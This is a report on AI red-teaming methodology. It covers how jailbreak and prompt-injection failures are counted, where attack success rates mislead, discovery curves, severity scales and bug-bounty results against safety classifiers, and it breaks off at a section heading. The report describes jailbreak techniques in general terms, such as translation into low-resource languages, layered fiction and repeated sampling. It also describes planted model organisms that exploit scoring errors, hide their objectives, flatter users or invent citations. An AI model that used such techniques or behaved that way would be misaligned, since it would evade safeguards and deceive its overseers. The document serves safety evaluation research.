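# Red-team discovery rates: what share of exploitable AI failures testers find, and how much fixing them reduces deployed risk

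## What red teams report and how failures are counted

A red team attacks a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to find its weaknesses before a hostile user does. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

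How much reassurance a red-team exercise offers depends on what share of the existing failures the testers found and how much harm is prevented by fixing the ones they found. A failure here means a way of making an AI system do something its developer meant to prevent. A finding is a failure that a tester has found and reported.

The best-known kind of failure is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one kind of answer. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though testers disagree about what share counts as "most". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on at least 75% of the test requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic,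 which develops the Claude models, describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, but gives no number.

Prompt injection targets the user or developer of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools). The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent reads and follows them. Some security professionals use the term more broadly and treat jailbreaking as one technique of prompt injection.

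Developers have their own red teams, and outside researchers such as FAR.AI's test several companies' models side by side. Contractors supply specialist knowledge. Timm and colleagues used two firms to find experts who could check their test requests on weapons and hacking. Government institutes also test models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them. Bug-bounty programmes take findings from the public, and 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11* describes one that pays according to severity and impact. Some attacks are automated. Timm's team used software to assemble 1,000 attacks at random and send them to each model.

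Red teams report two kinds of results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes red teaming that provides an "existence proof" from red teaming that aims to measure. An existence proof is an example of one input that produced one forbidden output, and it is useful without statistics. A measurement is a count, a cost or a rate, and most of the problems arise with this kind of result.

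The scope of the reports also limits what anyone can conclude from them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on conventional cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described attacks on the model, but none reported scanning the surrounding system for weaknesses. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues note that real attackers target the weakest part of a system, wherever it is.

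### From failures to harm

Testers find some of the failures in a system, developers fix some of those, and some of the fixes hold. Attackers can still exploit the failures that remain.

Suppose a model has 200 failures. Testers find 80, the developer deploys fixes for 60 of them, and 45 of the fixes work. The testers have found 40% of the failures and 75% of the attempted fixes have worked, but attackers can still exploit 155 failures, or 77.5% of the original number. The testers' report would list the 80 failures they found and give no indication that another 120 exist.

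Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, mitigate it and then verify that the fix has not introduced new problems. They argue that red teaming without these steps is just for show. But even when done perfectly, these steps address only the failures that testers found, not the 120 they missed.

Residual risk is the harm still expected after testing and fixing. Fixing half the failures may not halve it, because a few failures may account for most of the danger. The risk-weighted share found therefore weights each failure by the harm expected from it in use.

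### What an attack success rate leaves out

Red teams routinely publish an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts or attack goals that succeed under a stated budget. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because most studies report the share of goals, so a harmful request counts as a success if any attack aimed at it worked.

The share found is the number of distinct failures testers find divided by the number that exist, which nobody observes. It differs from an attack success rate (ASR), whose denominator is the number of requests or attempts testers chose to make.

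A tester can therefore have a high attack success rate (ASR) but find only a small share of the failures, or the reverse. A tester with one universal jailbreak may report an ASR of 95% after finding a single failure out of hundreds. Once the developer blocks that jailbreak, the ASR may fall close to zero while the other failures remain. Another tester might succeed in only 1% of 10,000 attempts and still find every failure.

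Timm and colleagues' random search shows the gap in a real case. Their toolkit can combine known jailbreak techniques in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations, and 63 were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI's flagship model at the time. If the sample was roughly representative, about 6.3% of all combinations, or more than six million, would pass the same test, and the search found about one in 100,000 of them.

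### When two success rates can be compared

Most people use attack success rates (ASRs) to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons don't support such claims. They treat an ASR as an estimate of something beyond the experiment, much as survival in a drug trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. Two ASRs can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence) and each experiment really measures its quantity (measurement validity). Testers should therefore state what counts as success, which goals attackers are likely to pursue, and what resources and constraints those attackers have.

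Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B, in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 31%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient got one response per request. Generation Exploitation got 392, eight from each of 49 settings of the model, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. If the model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 responses is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%, without any skill on the attacker's part. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two scores to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

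Researchers sent 160 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly variable, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but there is little reason to call a jailbreak method an advance if it doesn't clearly outperform repeating the request.

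An ASR can be misleading if the test requests don't clearly violate the policy being tested. That earlier evaluation reported an ASR above 80% for prohibited political activities on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in the category and judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

It can also fail at the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of non-successes that it wrongly passes. The ASR to expect is then

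TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical models for which attacks succeed on half of all requests, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured ASRs are still 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge's errors differ between them. On the first model, it recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, those rates are 76% and 16%.

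The same formula applies to Timm and colleagues' 75% threshold. When they checked their automated judge against 600 hand-labelled answers, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the other answers as jailbreaks. If those rates held for every attack, a method would have to work on about 98% of requests to have an expected measured rate of 75%. This figure is rough because they balanced much of the sample between apparent successes and failures, but it suggests that 63 is an undercount. They acknowledge that their judge may have missed some jailbreaks.

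*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much an attack's score can depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (models anyone can download), using the same 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0%, the highest of the eight, when the judge checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, when the judge assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 selected answers and found that 31 had simply translated the request back into English.

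Changing the attacks' budgets had a similar effect. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for one that wraps the request in layered science fiction. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the fiction attack five responses instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. The fiction attack then led, 66% to 16%. They did not repeat the full experiment or validate the second judge for this use, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The reversals are harder to dismiss because they result from choices that often differ between published studies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) says attack success rates are hard to compare across existing benchmarks because of such differences, from the definition of a hazard to the scoring rule.

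### What counts as one failure

A count of findings avoids some of these problems, but it needs a unit. In this report, several prompts that work for the same reason count as one failure. Four cases are hard to classify under this rule.

Timm and colleagues build their attacks from 67 techniques. Of these, 23 are "core strategies" that carry the harmful request, for example by presenting it as a gap to fill in a technical document. The others add elements such as a fictional persona, an encoding or a follow-up question. They count "variants", each of which fixes every detail of an attack, down to the file format in which the text appears. Two jailbreaks that differ only in file format therefore count as two in their total, but as one failure under the same-reason rule.

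Counting successful strategies instead of successful variants can change the ranking of models. Besides the random pool, Timm and colleagues tested 500 variants assembled by an experienced red-teamer. They spread both pools evenly over the 23 core strategies. The expert pool had about 22 variants per strategy, so 385 successes must involve at least 18 strategies. The other ranges below are calculated the same way.

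| What counts as one finding | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Each universal variant, random pool of 1,000 | 63 | 18 |
| Each core strategy behind those variants | 2 to 23 | 1 to 18 |
| Each universal variant, expert pool of 500 | 385 | 231 |
| Each core strategy behind those variants | 18 to 23 | 11 to 23 |

Grok 4.5 has two thirds more universal jailbreaks than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro when variants in the expert pool are counted, but the two could be level when strategies are counted. The sixfold increase in Grok's universal jailbreaks from the random pool to the expert pool may not reflect new failures either. The two pools succeeded on much the same combinations of model and domain, and Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

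Merging or splitting failures also changes the share found, because it changes both the number found and the total. If there are 20 tricks with 1,000 working wordings each, and a tester reports 100 wordings spread over 10 of the tricks, the share found is 50% by trick and 0.5% by wording.

Merging variants of an attack into one failure can also hide requests that remain exploitable. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose a measure called union coverage, the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack can break. If one variant breaks 40 requests out of 100 and a second breaks 40, with 10 in common, the best single ASR is 40% and the union coverage is 70%. A developer who records both as one failure and tests the fix against only the first variant could miss 30 requests that the second still breaks. The same-reason rule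 also works only if someone knows the reason, and Sinha and colleagues observe that it is often difficult to tell why an AI system failed. They suggest borrowing from software security, which has separate catalogues for types of weakness (CWE) and individual flaws in particular products (CVE). For AI, that means recording the class of attack and each specific instance separately. This seems the safest practice, because testers can merge detailed records later but can't recover them from a total.

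Timm and colleagues count jailbreaks that are universal in more than one domain in two ways. Their headline total counts each one once, while their breakdown counts it in every domain where it is universal, so the domain figures add up to more than the total. The difference matters when a developer fixes one domain and leaves the others. On Grok 4.3, ten of the expert's variants were universal in biology. On Grok 4.5 none were, while the other four domains had as many as before or more. If one of those ten is still universal in chemistry, the headline total still includes it, despite the improvement in biology. Counting each jailbreak once per domain would show that improvement, but it can list the same mechanism up to five times. The per-domain count is more useful for estimating harm, because the harms differ by domain, while the single count is more useful for estimating how much of the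 problem testers understand.

Whether testers find a failure also depends on chance, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The same attack prompt can fail 499 times and then succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1/500, that is 0.2% for a single try, 63% for 500 tries and 98% for 2,000. A person typing by hand will therefore probably miss a failure that a program sending thousands of requests would almost certainly find.

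Nguyen and colleagues saw the effect without using any jailbreak. They gave Llama 2 7B 50 unaltered requests and scored its answers with the judge that checks whether they are specific and convincing. With one try per request, none succeeded. With 100 tries per request, half of the requests succeeded at least once, though an informal reading by hand put the figure nearer 42%. A one-in-500 success therefore belongs in the count for some budgets and not for others, so the tester has to state the budget. The tester must also be able to recognise the success, because a judge that wrongly passes 2.3% of bad answers would flag eleven or twelve of the 499 misses along with it.

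The last case is an output that breaks policy but helps no attacker. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen its conversations, to block many requests that are probably harmless. A prompt that gets one of these requests past the classifiers defeats a safeguard but gives its sender nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It classified a June 2026 finding as one, though the think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the finding's severity remains contested. A minor jailbreak is a failure under the definition used here, because the developer meant to block the request. It should not count for as much as a universal jailbreak for building weapons, and no choice of counting unit will account for that difference.

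### Grading severity

Findings that differ this much in severity cannot simply be added up. Software security has long had a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In summer 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

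Four axes determine the level. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works; a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, so a public jailbreak gets the top score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

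The assessor adds the four scores to reach a provisional level. If the score for capability gain is zero, the assessment ends and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, when the jailbreak has already produced a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, when no near-term mitigation exists, or when the jailbreak combines with other open findings.

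A jailbreak's severity level depends on the date as well as on the jailbreak itself. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, assuming no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak with the same output would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

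Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, but does not say how many times. The severity-weighted share of failures found depends heavily on that number. Suppose testers find 100 low-severity jailbreaks and miss one critical one. By plain count, they have found 99% of the failures. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, the critical jailbreak weighs as much as 27 low ones, and the weighted share is 79%. If each level is ten times as serious, it weighs as much as 1,000, and the share is 9%.

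Practitioners have seen a severity score go wrong before. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter's response to the proposal, recalls that organisations spent years setting repair deadlines by CVSS scores that ignored whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could even reach it. The draft jailbreak scale has a similar gap. The same technique would get the same level against a customer-service chatbot as against an agent with access to a company's production systems. The newsletter also objects to model developers owning the scale by which others judge their models, and would rather see it merge with AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that the security organisation OWASP is developing. (The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.)

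The draft scale also covers only cyber misuse. It has no level for a jailbreak that yields help with a nerve agent, so even a tester who adopted it in full could not use it to add up findings across the five domains that Timm and colleagues tested.

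## How the share found grows with testing time

Once testers have decided what counts as one failure, they can plot the number of distinct failures found against the effort spent. This plot, called the discovery curve, typically rises steeply and then flattens, but the flattening does not necessarily mean that few failures remain.

To see when that is true, suppose testers have the same chance p of finding a particular failure on each day of work. As with repeated tries of a single prompt, they find it within n days with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected share found is the average of this probability over all N failures in the system:

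expected share found after n days = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Here p_i is the daily chance of finding failure i. The formula assumes that testers don't get better at finding a given failure over time and that nobody changes the system while they work.

### Twenty easy failures and eighty hard ones

In a hypothetical system with 100 failures, 20 are easy to find, each with a daily discovery probability of p = 0.2, and 80 are hard, with p = 0.005. On the first day, testers can expect 20 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.005 = 4.4 findings. After ten days they have found about 18 of the easy failures and four of the hard ones, or 22 out of 100. On the eleventh day they can expect only 0.8 new findings, so the curve looks flat even though 78 failures are left.

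| Days of testing | Failures found, out of 100 | New findings expected the next day | Risk-weighted share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 0% |
| 10 | 22 | 0.8 | 82% |
| 20 | 27 | 0.4 | 91% |
| 100 | 52 | 0.2 | 94% |
| 415 | 90 | 0.05 | 99% |

The last column assumes that users run into the failures in the same proportions as testers do, and that every failure does the same harm. Each easy failure then carries 40 times the weight of a hard one, and the 22 failures found after ten days account for 82% of the total risk. The remaining 18% equals the ratio of expected findings on day 11 (0.8) to those on day 1 (4.4), because each remaining failure adds its own p to both the next day's expected findings and the remaining risk. Under these assumptions, daily findings fall in proportion to risk, so a flat curve means that little of the original risk remains.

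Both 22% and 82% are correct, but they suit different decisions. The 82% is more useful for estimating how often ordinary users will stumble on a failure, or whether another week of testing would make much difference to them. The 22% matters more for deciding whether to rely on patching failures one by one, and how many new reports to prepare for after release. It also matters when attackers search on purpose, since they need only one failure and many can search at once. If 1,000 people each attack the released system for a day with the same odds as the testers, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them finds any given hard failure.

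The 82% figure also assumes that all failures do equal harm. If each hard failure does ten times as much damage as an easy one, the risk-weighted share found after ten days drops to 47%.

### Older results from usability and software testing

Researchers studied curves of this kind long before anyone red-teamed a language model. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A mathematical model of the finding of usability problems*, looked at 11 studies in which test users or expert evaluators searched for flaws in an interface. They found that a simple formula fitted the results well:

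problems found by i people = N × (1 − (1 − λ)^i)

N is the total number of problems and λ is the average share that one person finds. Nielsen later gave 31% as a typical value of λ. At that rate, five people find about 84% of the problems, which is where the popular advice to test with five users comes from.

The formula uses a single λ for all failures, so it overestimates the share found when some are much harder to find than others. In the 100-failure example, the average p is 0.044. With that rate for every failure, the formula predicts 36 findings after ten days and 99 after 100 days, while the true expected numbers are 22 and 52. The easy failures raise the average, but testers can find each of them only once. Fitting the curve to test results doesn't fix this. A single-rate curve drawn through the expected counts for days five and ten levels off at about 26 failures, so a team that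 trusted it would believe after ten days that it had found 83% of the failures, when the expected share is 22%.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) dealt with this variation in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, which tries to explain why large software systems become reliable more slowly than single-rate models predict. A simplified version of their argument, which borrows from statistical physics, assumes that developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure. After testing time t, a fault with rate p is still present with probability of about e^(−pt), so it adds about p × e^(−pt) to the expected failure rate. For a given t, this contribution is largest when p = 1/t, because testers have already found nearly all the much more frequent faults, and much rarer ones hardly ever cause failures. The faults that contribute most therefore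 become rarer as testing continues. If the faults are spread evenly across many orders of magnitude of p, their contributions add up to a failure rate proportional to 1/t.

This means reducing the remaining failure rate to a tenth takes ten times as much testing in total. If there are ten faults for every tenfold step in p, testers find about ten between day 10 and day 100, and another ten between day 100 and day 1,000. The total keeps rising until they run out of rare faults, although over a few weeks it looks as if it has leveled off.

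### Time to the first universal jailbreak

The most widely quoted figures for AI systems come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. The Institute's red team attacked two leading models released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak that would yield help with biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find one in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long. The team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

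Xander Davies, who leads the red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He explains that the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, but needed a new attack for the second. The seven hours therefore include the work of inventing an attack, which the 10 minutes leave out because other people had already done it.

Each figure is also a single measurement. If finding a jailbreak were pure luck, with a constant chance of success per minute, an observed ratio of 40 between two such times would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 1,600 for the true ratio. Expert search is not pure luck, and the need for a new attack is itself evidence of progress, but the ratio of 40 deserves little weight.

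The increase also occurs in a heavily defended domain. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into safeguards. More capable models were barely more robust than others.

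Even a precise time to the first jailbreak would give only the initial slope of the discovery curve. If testers find each universal jailbreak i at an hourly rate p_i, the expected wait for the first is 1/Σp_i. An average wait of seven hours could mean that the model has one jailbreak that takes seven hours to find, or 70 that would take 490 hours each. Fixing the first jailbreak found would solve the problem if there were only one, but would hardly change it if there were 70.

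More recent figures are also in hours, but they are for hacking, so they don't extend the biological comparison. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify the final result. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, probably from the same test. The security vendor Penligent cites OpenAI's documentation as stating that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

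FAR.AI measures effort in money instead. In July 2026 it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, and the costs differed by a factor of more than 100. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI's tests combined simple public techniques, and other kinds of search have different discovery curves.

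### Red-teaming the first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published much more detail about the effort that went into testing its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a two-month bug-bounty programme for prototype classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of whom had some jailbreaking experience. They counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three. Participants had to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000, and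 Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the participants' hours from usage logs because nobody had recorded them directly. They divided the logs into intervals of fixed length and counted a participant as working in any interval that contained at least one of their queries. During the programme, they also asked participants how long they had worked, and they chose the interval length that best matched the 69 replies. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the cautious end of that range. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the whole estimate too high.

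Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were valid, on topic and not superseded. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, though nine answered more than six questions at that level. No report answered more than five questions in full detail, and the most successful participant answered six that way across all their reports. Many of the high-scoring answers were also less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had often found ways to get high scores from the automated grader with long or vaguely related technical text.

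The questions differed widely in difficulty. Only four reports contained a half-detailed answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. Variation in p like this makes a discovery curve flatten early.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after a classifier had flagged its output. They did not count it because the classifier had worked. It should count in an estimate of deployed risk, since an attacker would not care which component was broken. The test result is also weak evidence about a usable product, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

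In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week and invited the public to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first-generation system. This appears to refer to the public demo, since the two-month programme produced none.

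If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported no successes. The timing also casts doubt on the assumption of a constant p. If each of the four successes had been equally likely to come on any of the seven days, the chance of all four coming on the last two days would be (2/7)^4, or about 1 in 150. Participants had to work through the questions in order, and they learned as they went. An automated grader, which a real attacker would not have, told them whether each answer passed. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000.

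### Red-teaming the next generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four systems. The first implements the earlier design, with separate classifiers for input and output. It guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 per universal jailbreak. The second has a single "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with the question. The third saves money by sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. The fourth, the production system, first screens exchanges with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity.

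In these tests, an attack is a high-risk finding if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
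| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

Testers estimated that the four attacks that fully broke the earlier design took an average of 27 hours to develop. The one attack that broke the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and their one high-risk finding took 30 hours.

The trend is in the right direction, but the last step is based on a single high-risk finding in 198,000 queries. At the earlier design's rate, that many queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk findings, with a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-stage system's rate, the chance of one or none would have been about 48%. The production system may well be more robust than the two-stage system, but these tests can't show it.

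The rules also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with marking guides. It also paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six questions is still a high-risk finding, so the lower reward may have reduced the number of high-risk findings without any change in the system.

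The figure of zero for the two-stage system covers only the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What an hour of testing leaves out

Hours are a natural unit for a discovery curve, but in these studies the totals depend partly on how hours were counted. For the production system, Cunningham and colleagues counted time in five-minute intervals. A tester who sends one query and then thinks for 40 minutes is credited with five minutes, while a program left running overnight adds eight hours. The 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours average one every 32 seconds, which suggests that programs sent many of them. This mattered less in the first bounty programme, where Sharma and colleagues' estimate changed by less than 150 hours when they excluded queries that arrived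 faster than a person could send them.

Total hours also don't show how long each person kept trying. The 4,720 hours in the first programme average about 26 per active participant. Successful attacks on the later version of that design took 27 hours on average, so many participants may have stopped before they had a realistic chance. If breaking the production system takes 100 hours of sustained work, as it did with the exchange classifier, 1,736 hours allows only 17 such attempts.

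Suppose a jailbreak requires two separate tricks, and a tester has a 1% chance per hour of discovering each one. Tests that would all be reported as 1,000 hours of red-teaming can then have very different chances of finding the jailbreak. If 1,000 people work alone for one hour each, the chance that any of them discovers both tricks is about 10%. If 100 people work alone for ten hours each, it is about 60%. One person working for 1,000 hours is almost certain to discover both.

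If the 1,000 people with one hour each post every trick they discover, they do as well as the single tester with 1,000 hours. People competing for a bounty have a reason to keep their tricks secret, but attackers on a public forum can build on each other's work. Testers who already know tricks from earlier models have an advantage that their testing hours don't measure, as the Institute's 10-minute jailbreak illustrates.

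## How testers differ, and what share of known flaws they find

Nobody can measure the share of failures testers find without knowing how many exist. Researchers therefore plant flaws in a system, or choose a system whose flaws they already know, and ask testers who haven't been told about the flaws to look for them.

### Thirty reviewers and seven known vulnerabilities

In the early 2010s, researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application and report its security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, all of common types, and no developer found them all. Developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate or effective, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

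None of the 30 reviewers found all seven vulnerabilities, but this is weaker evidence of poor reviewing than it may seem. If every reviewer had an independent 50% chance of finding each vulnerability, a given reviewer would have a 0.8% chance (0.5^7) of finding all seven, and there would be a 79% chance that none of the 30 did. If the chance of finding each vulnerability were 80%, at least one perfect score would have been almost certain, so the result mainly rules out very good reviewers.

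Adding reviewers quickly increases the share of vulnerabilities found when the reviewers miss different ones. If each reviewer independently had a 50% chance of finding each vulnerability, three reviewers would together find 88% of them on average, and five would find 97%. But if a vulnerability were so obscure that only one reviewer in 20 noticed it, ten reviewers would have just a 40% chance of finding it.

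In a later online experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that did not check its input properly, then reviewed it again after a prompt. Participants found the vulnerability far more easily when the code made a well-known attack visible. Without that clue, many missed it even after the prompt. How often people reviewed code and how much they thought about security while programming also mattered, which may be why general experience was such a poor guide in the earlier experiment.

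### Hidden behaviours planted in language models

Researchers plant a flaw in a language model by training it to misbehave in a particular way. They call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

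Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. These included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained one model on example conversations and another on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained a copy of each not to confess by a weaker method and another copy by a stronger one, which gave four models per behaviour and 56 in all.

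The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It was told that each target model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of every target model with each set of tools, or 896 audits per set.

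| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus conversations in which the model writes the user's next message, set up by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus openings that the model's answers must start with, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
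| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model accounted for most of the difference. When the auditor had to write its own text for the model to continue, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of the audits it never used the tool. Some tools made the results worse. The honesty tool often led models to falsely claim misbehaviour, and the auditor followed these false leads. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that could only chat.

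Some behaviours were also much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the auditor found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. This variation flattens a discovery curve. If every behaviour had been equally easy to find, a second independent chat-only audit would have raised the share found from 35.5% to 58%, as much as the best tool did. In practice a second audit would add less, because the auditor tends to find the same behaviours again.

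The way Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour affected the auditor's success about as much as its tools did. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and in 22.2% when the model had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. On these hardest models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

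The scoring was generous. A developer who received ten guesses would have to check them all without knowing in advance whether there was anything to find. But a more capable auditor might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the tools to raise the scores.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

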